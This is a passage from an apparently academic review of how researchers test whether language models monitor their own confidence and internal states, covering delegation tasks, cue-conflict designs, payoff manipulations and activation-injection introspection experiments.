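A system can also regulate itself well without privileged access. A model that sampled eight answers and delegated when they disagreed would fail the criterion, because an outsider could run the same procedure with the same amount of compute. Yet when Yang and colleagues compared ways for Qwen3-4B to choose between solving a problem and delegating it, methods of this kind did better than methods that used only the problem. Animals may be able to do something similar. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*,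 looked for hand wavering as three chimpanzees made easier and harder choices on a touch screen. An observer could see the wavering too, but a chimpanzee could still use its own hesitation as a reason to be careful. People also rely on external cues, so Subias and colleagues question whether researchers should automatically rule out metacognition when an animal uses them.

Singh and colleagues think the criterion is too weak. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a limit. The program could have privileged access and be very accurate, but it would not represent its activations as its own states, which they require for introspection in a strong sense.

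A useful warning signal may be enough for a model to choose between answering and delegating. Evidence of privileged access shows where a model's information comes from, but not whether the model applies that information to a new task or adjusts to new payoffs, so a researcher needs several tests.

### Prediction beyond cues and observers

If a model's decisions depend only on visible features of the question, its own confidence shouldn't help predict them once the researcher controls for those features. The Delegate Game tested this by controlling for surface cues. Controlling for other models' confidence on the same questions as well would test whether the model's own confidence helps predict its decisions beyond what outside observers can judge.

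The test can wrongly indicate self-monitoring if the controls are crude, as with the ratings of heat in Westfall and Yarkoni's example. It can also miss real self-monitoring, because two models trained on similar text will often be unsure of the same obscure facts. Even if each model consults its own state, the other's confidence would predict its decisions almost as well as its own confidence does. Questions on which the models differ are much more informative, as Ashuach and colleagues found when they compared activations.

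Models seem to have an advantage in predicting what they will write. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a particular word of their next response, or the choice they would make in a moral dilemma after reasoning. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. In two other tasks, a model had to identify which of five similar prompts had led to its response, or recover a secret word from clues it had written. Overall, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021).

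That is evidence that the model has privileged access to its own behavior, but not to whether its answers are correct. A model asked what its first word would be can run much the same computation that would produce the word, but it has no similar way to check whether the word is correct.

### When cue and confidence conflict

On most questions, a rule of thumb and a confidence-based policy lead to the same action, because hard-looking questions are usually hard. A conflict test uses questions where the actions differ. These can be hard-looking questions that the model reliably answers correctly, or easy-looking ones where it is guessing, such as a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life.

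The table gives delegation rates for three imaginary models. One delegates based on how hard the question looks, another based on its confidence, and the third uses each policy for half its decisions.

| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Question looks easy** | Rule of thumb: 20%<br>Confidence-based: 20%<br>Mixture: 20% | Rule of thumb: 20%<br>Confidence-based: 80%<br>Mixture: 50% |
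| **Question looks hard** | Rule of thumb: 80%<br>Confidence-based: 20%<br>Mixture: 50% | Rule of thumb: 80%<br>Confidence-based: 80%<br>Mixture: 80% |

The three models behave alike on questions in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and most questions in an ordinary test fall in those two cells. If only 50 of 1,000 questions fall in each of the other two, the remaining 900 don't help tell the models apart.

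When conflicts are rare, errors in measuring confidence can also make a purely confidence-based model look like one that mixes confidence with a rule of thumb. Suppose there are 450 questions in each of the two agreeing cells and 50 in each conflict cell, and that the researcher's measure of confidence is wrong for 10% of questions. Among the hard-looking questions, the measure labels as confident 45 of the 50 that the model is confident about, but also 45 of the 450 that it is unsure about. Half the questions in the measured conflict cell therefore don't belong there. If the model delegates 20% of the questions it is confident about and 80% of those it is unsure about, it will delegate 50% of that cell, the same as the mixture.

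Measuring confidence twice and keeping only the questions on which the two measurements agree leaves fewer misplaced questions. If the errors are independent, the cell will contain about 40 correctly placed questions and 4 or 5 misplaced ones. The confidence-based model will then delegate about 26% of these questions, which is easy to tell from 50%. In practice the errors may not be independent, so the two measurements should use different methods or prompts.

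In another experiment, Song and colleagues ran something close to a conflict test. They asked the same four models for a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2, then had each model judge its own temperature. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. If the researchers had used only ordinary prompts, a link between odd sentences and high temperatures could have been mistaken for self-knowledge.

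A system that fails on conflict questions may still monitor itself, but with an internal signal that depends on the misleading cue. Misleading familiarity affects people's feelings of knowing, and Subias and colleagues report that monkeys also misjudge their performance when indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures are, are misleading. To check whether this explains the failure, the researcher has to measure the system's confidence on the conflict questions and see whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones.

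### New response formats

A model may learn to give one kind of reply, such as "T" for certain topics, without having a general signal of what it knows. A general signal should also affect its bets, stated confidence and requests for help. MIRROR's five measures of caution had an average correlation of 0.09, which suggests that any such signal has a limited effect. Naphade and colleagues also found that a model that did well on one of their self-prediction tasks often did not do well on the others.

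A failure to transfer can have a more trivial cause, such as a change in the answer labels. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a pattern to three open models' activations at one of ten words in a prompt, or left the activations alone. The model had to output the label of the affected word or "none". Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 84% of trials when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, but in 39% when they were number words in shuffled order. Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported "none" in 97% of untouched trials with ordered letters, but in only 13% with shuffled digits.

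The labels contained no information about the change to the models' activations, so the difference must come from how the models turned what they had detected into a reply. A researcher who had used only shuffled labels would have underestimated all three models.

Successful transfer to a new format can make a rule of thumb look like self-monitoring, because a rule such as "be cautious about obscure topics" works in any format. The same doubt applies to the uncertainty directions in Llama 3.3 70B. Testing transfer on conflict questions would be more demanding, because a rule about obscurity should fail on them in the new format too.

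### New payoffs

A fixed habit can't explain decisions that change with the payoffs, but a rule based on a surface cue can, because its threshold can move just as a confidence threshold can. In the critics' model of Murph, making skipping more attractive widens the range of densities he skips, just as moving the two cut-offs does in the self-monitoring model. The researcher therefore has to look at which questions switch between answered and skipped when the payoffs change, particularly those where cue and confidence disagree.

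The payoffs also have to make monitoring worthwhile. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) simulated animals that could attempt a task for a reward R or decline it for a guaranteed payoff of 1. An animal with success probability p should attempt the task when pR is greater than 1. The population could evolve either accurate self-assessment, which carried a penalty, or a fixed bias toward attempting or declining.

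Suppose R is 2 and the animal's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Always attempting and always declining both earn an average of 1 per trial. An animal that assesses itself perfectly earns 1.25, because it declines the harder half of the trials, earning 1 on each, and averages 1.5 on the easier half. If R is 4 and the average chance of success is 75%, always attempting earns 3. With one of the spreads of difficulty Watson used, perfect self-assessment earns about 3.02, before the deduction for self-assessing. In his simulations of this case, animals with more self-assessment did about as well as those with less self-assessment and a stronger bias.

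A model trained or tested under payoffs like the second set has almost no reason to use its confidence, so we learn little from its failure to do so. Raising RiskEval's penalty from 10 to 100 has a similar problem because it moves the threshold by only 8 points. Failing a well-designed payoff test is more informative, but the model may have failed because it got the arithmetic wrong. In experiments by You and colleagues, models often chose badly even when the prompt supplied all the numbers.

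### Changing the internal signal

Steering changes a model's activations but not the text it reads, so no feature of the question can explain a resulting change in the decision. Researchers have used steering to change how often Gemma and Llama abstain or delegate. However, the added pattern may act on the decision directly rather than through confidence, and the Gemma experiment has this weakness.

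A good test should vary the teammate's accuracy, as well as compare the confidence pattern with a random one and with one for outputting "T", the answer that delegates. If steering only lowers confidence, it should cause little delegation to a teammate who is nearly always wrong, whereas a simple push toward "T" would cause delegation to any teammate.

Experiments that insert "thoughts" into a model show how hard such controls are to get right. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Jack Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added the activation pattern for one of 821 concepts, such as bread, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the layer where detection was most common, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of its usable responses and Llama in 32%. Neither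 model reported one in the control trials, which had no injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

The models were much worse at identifying the thought. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Correct guesses came later in the response than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the steering before Qwen began to reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at the later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the steering then pushes them toward the right word.

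An earlier version of the paper, titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, also compared questions about the model's own state with questions about whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At some layers, the steered model reported injections in itself much more often than in the other model. The paper interpreted this as the model having direct access to its own state, since a model inferring an injection from general evidence should have said "yes" in both cases.

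But the prompt about the other model was also longer. When the researchers wrote a long prompt about the model itself, the high detection rates also disappeared at those layers. With a short prompt about another model, reports of injections became much more common, though often still less common than reports about the model itself. The researchers are now less confident in the direct-access interpretation. At one of the settings most favorable to that interpretation, Qwen also claimed in 29% of responses to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

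The experiment by Zou and colleagues avoids this problem, because a model can't identify which of ten words the researcher altered just by tending to say "yes". The models scored below chance when the team used random patterns of the same size. Accuracy was also low when the team put the concept's name in the prompt without altering the activations. The team also found that one group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, affected whether the model reported any change, and that one or two separate heads in a later layer helped select the position.

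Restoring the first group to its normal activity suppressed reports of a position even when the later heads still carried the location. A model could therefore contain the right information without reporting it, which is relevant to the failures described earlier.

Other models show an even wider gap between what their activations contain and what they report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is about chance level. A probe on the same activations detected the change with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained on this task got all 200 test trials right, which shows that the method can detect accurate reports.

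These two results are compatible. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and 300 concepts that worked best for each model, so their result shows what some models can detect under favorable conditions. Ferrara shows that such detection is far from general.

One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no reply, but it was less confident in that reply when Ferrara had altered its activations. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.65. Damage to the computation might lower confidence without any monitoring, so this isn't evidence that Qwen noticed the change. Still, a researcher who recorded only the reply would have missed a usable signal.

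None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect that it doesn't know an answer. Detecting that something is wrong could be enough for a model to delegate a problem, even if it can't tell what is wrong.

### Which tests the studies ran

The table applies the five tests to studies of confidence and decisions from earlier sections. "Partly" means the result supported self-monitoring but did not rule out a simpler explanation, or that it held for only some models.

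| Study | Beyond cues and observers | Cue conflict | New formats | New payoffs | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman (Delegate Game) | Partly passed | Not run | Partly passed | Partly passed | Not run |
| Kumaran and colleagues (abstention) | Partly passed | Not run | Not run | Partly passed | Partly passed |
| Moran and Whiting (shared difficulty) | Mostly failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
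| Wang and colleagues (RiskEval) | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed | Not run |
| Kalai and colleagues (SimpleQA penalties) | Not run | Not run | Not run | Partly passed | Not run |
| You and colleagues (paying for help) | Unclear | Not run | Not run | Failed | On costs only |
| Pal and colleagues (bets, searches, challenges) | Not run | Not run | Mixed | Not run | Not run |
| Wang (MIRROR) | Not run | Not run | Mostly failed | Not run | Not run |
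| Saxena and Upadhyay (inserted doubt) | Not run | Mostly failed | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Some of these entries need qualification. Ackerman controlled for surface cues but not for other models' confidence. The models he tested mostly delegated more to a better teammate, and his Pass Game gave broadly similar results in a new format. Kumaran and colleagues varied a stated threshold, which is easier to follow than a payoff. Their steering may also have changed Gemma's inclination to abstain as well as its confidence. Saxena and Upadhyay set a written sentence of doubt or confidence against the model's ability, so the cue was in the model's reasoning rather than the question.

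No study varied how hard a question looks independently of how confident the model is. Ackerman's numeric questions come close, since some models delegated them despite being good at them, but he found this conflict in the data rather than designing the test to create it. The rows also describe different models, so a pass in one row and a failure in another can't be combined to judge either model.

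One experiment on a single model could fill several of these gaps. Suppose a researcher collects one set of questions on which the model's confidence is 0.7 and another on which it is 0.4, each with equal numbers of easy-looking and hard-looking questions. With a teammate who is right half the time, the model should answer the first set and delegate the second. If the teammate's accuracy falls to 0.3, the model should answer both sets, however hard the questions look. If the teammate's accuracy rises to 0.8, the model should delegate both. A model that went by appearances could also delegate less to a worse teammate and more to a better one, but it would do so by answering more of the hard-looking questions or delegating more of the easy-looking ones, whatever its confidence.
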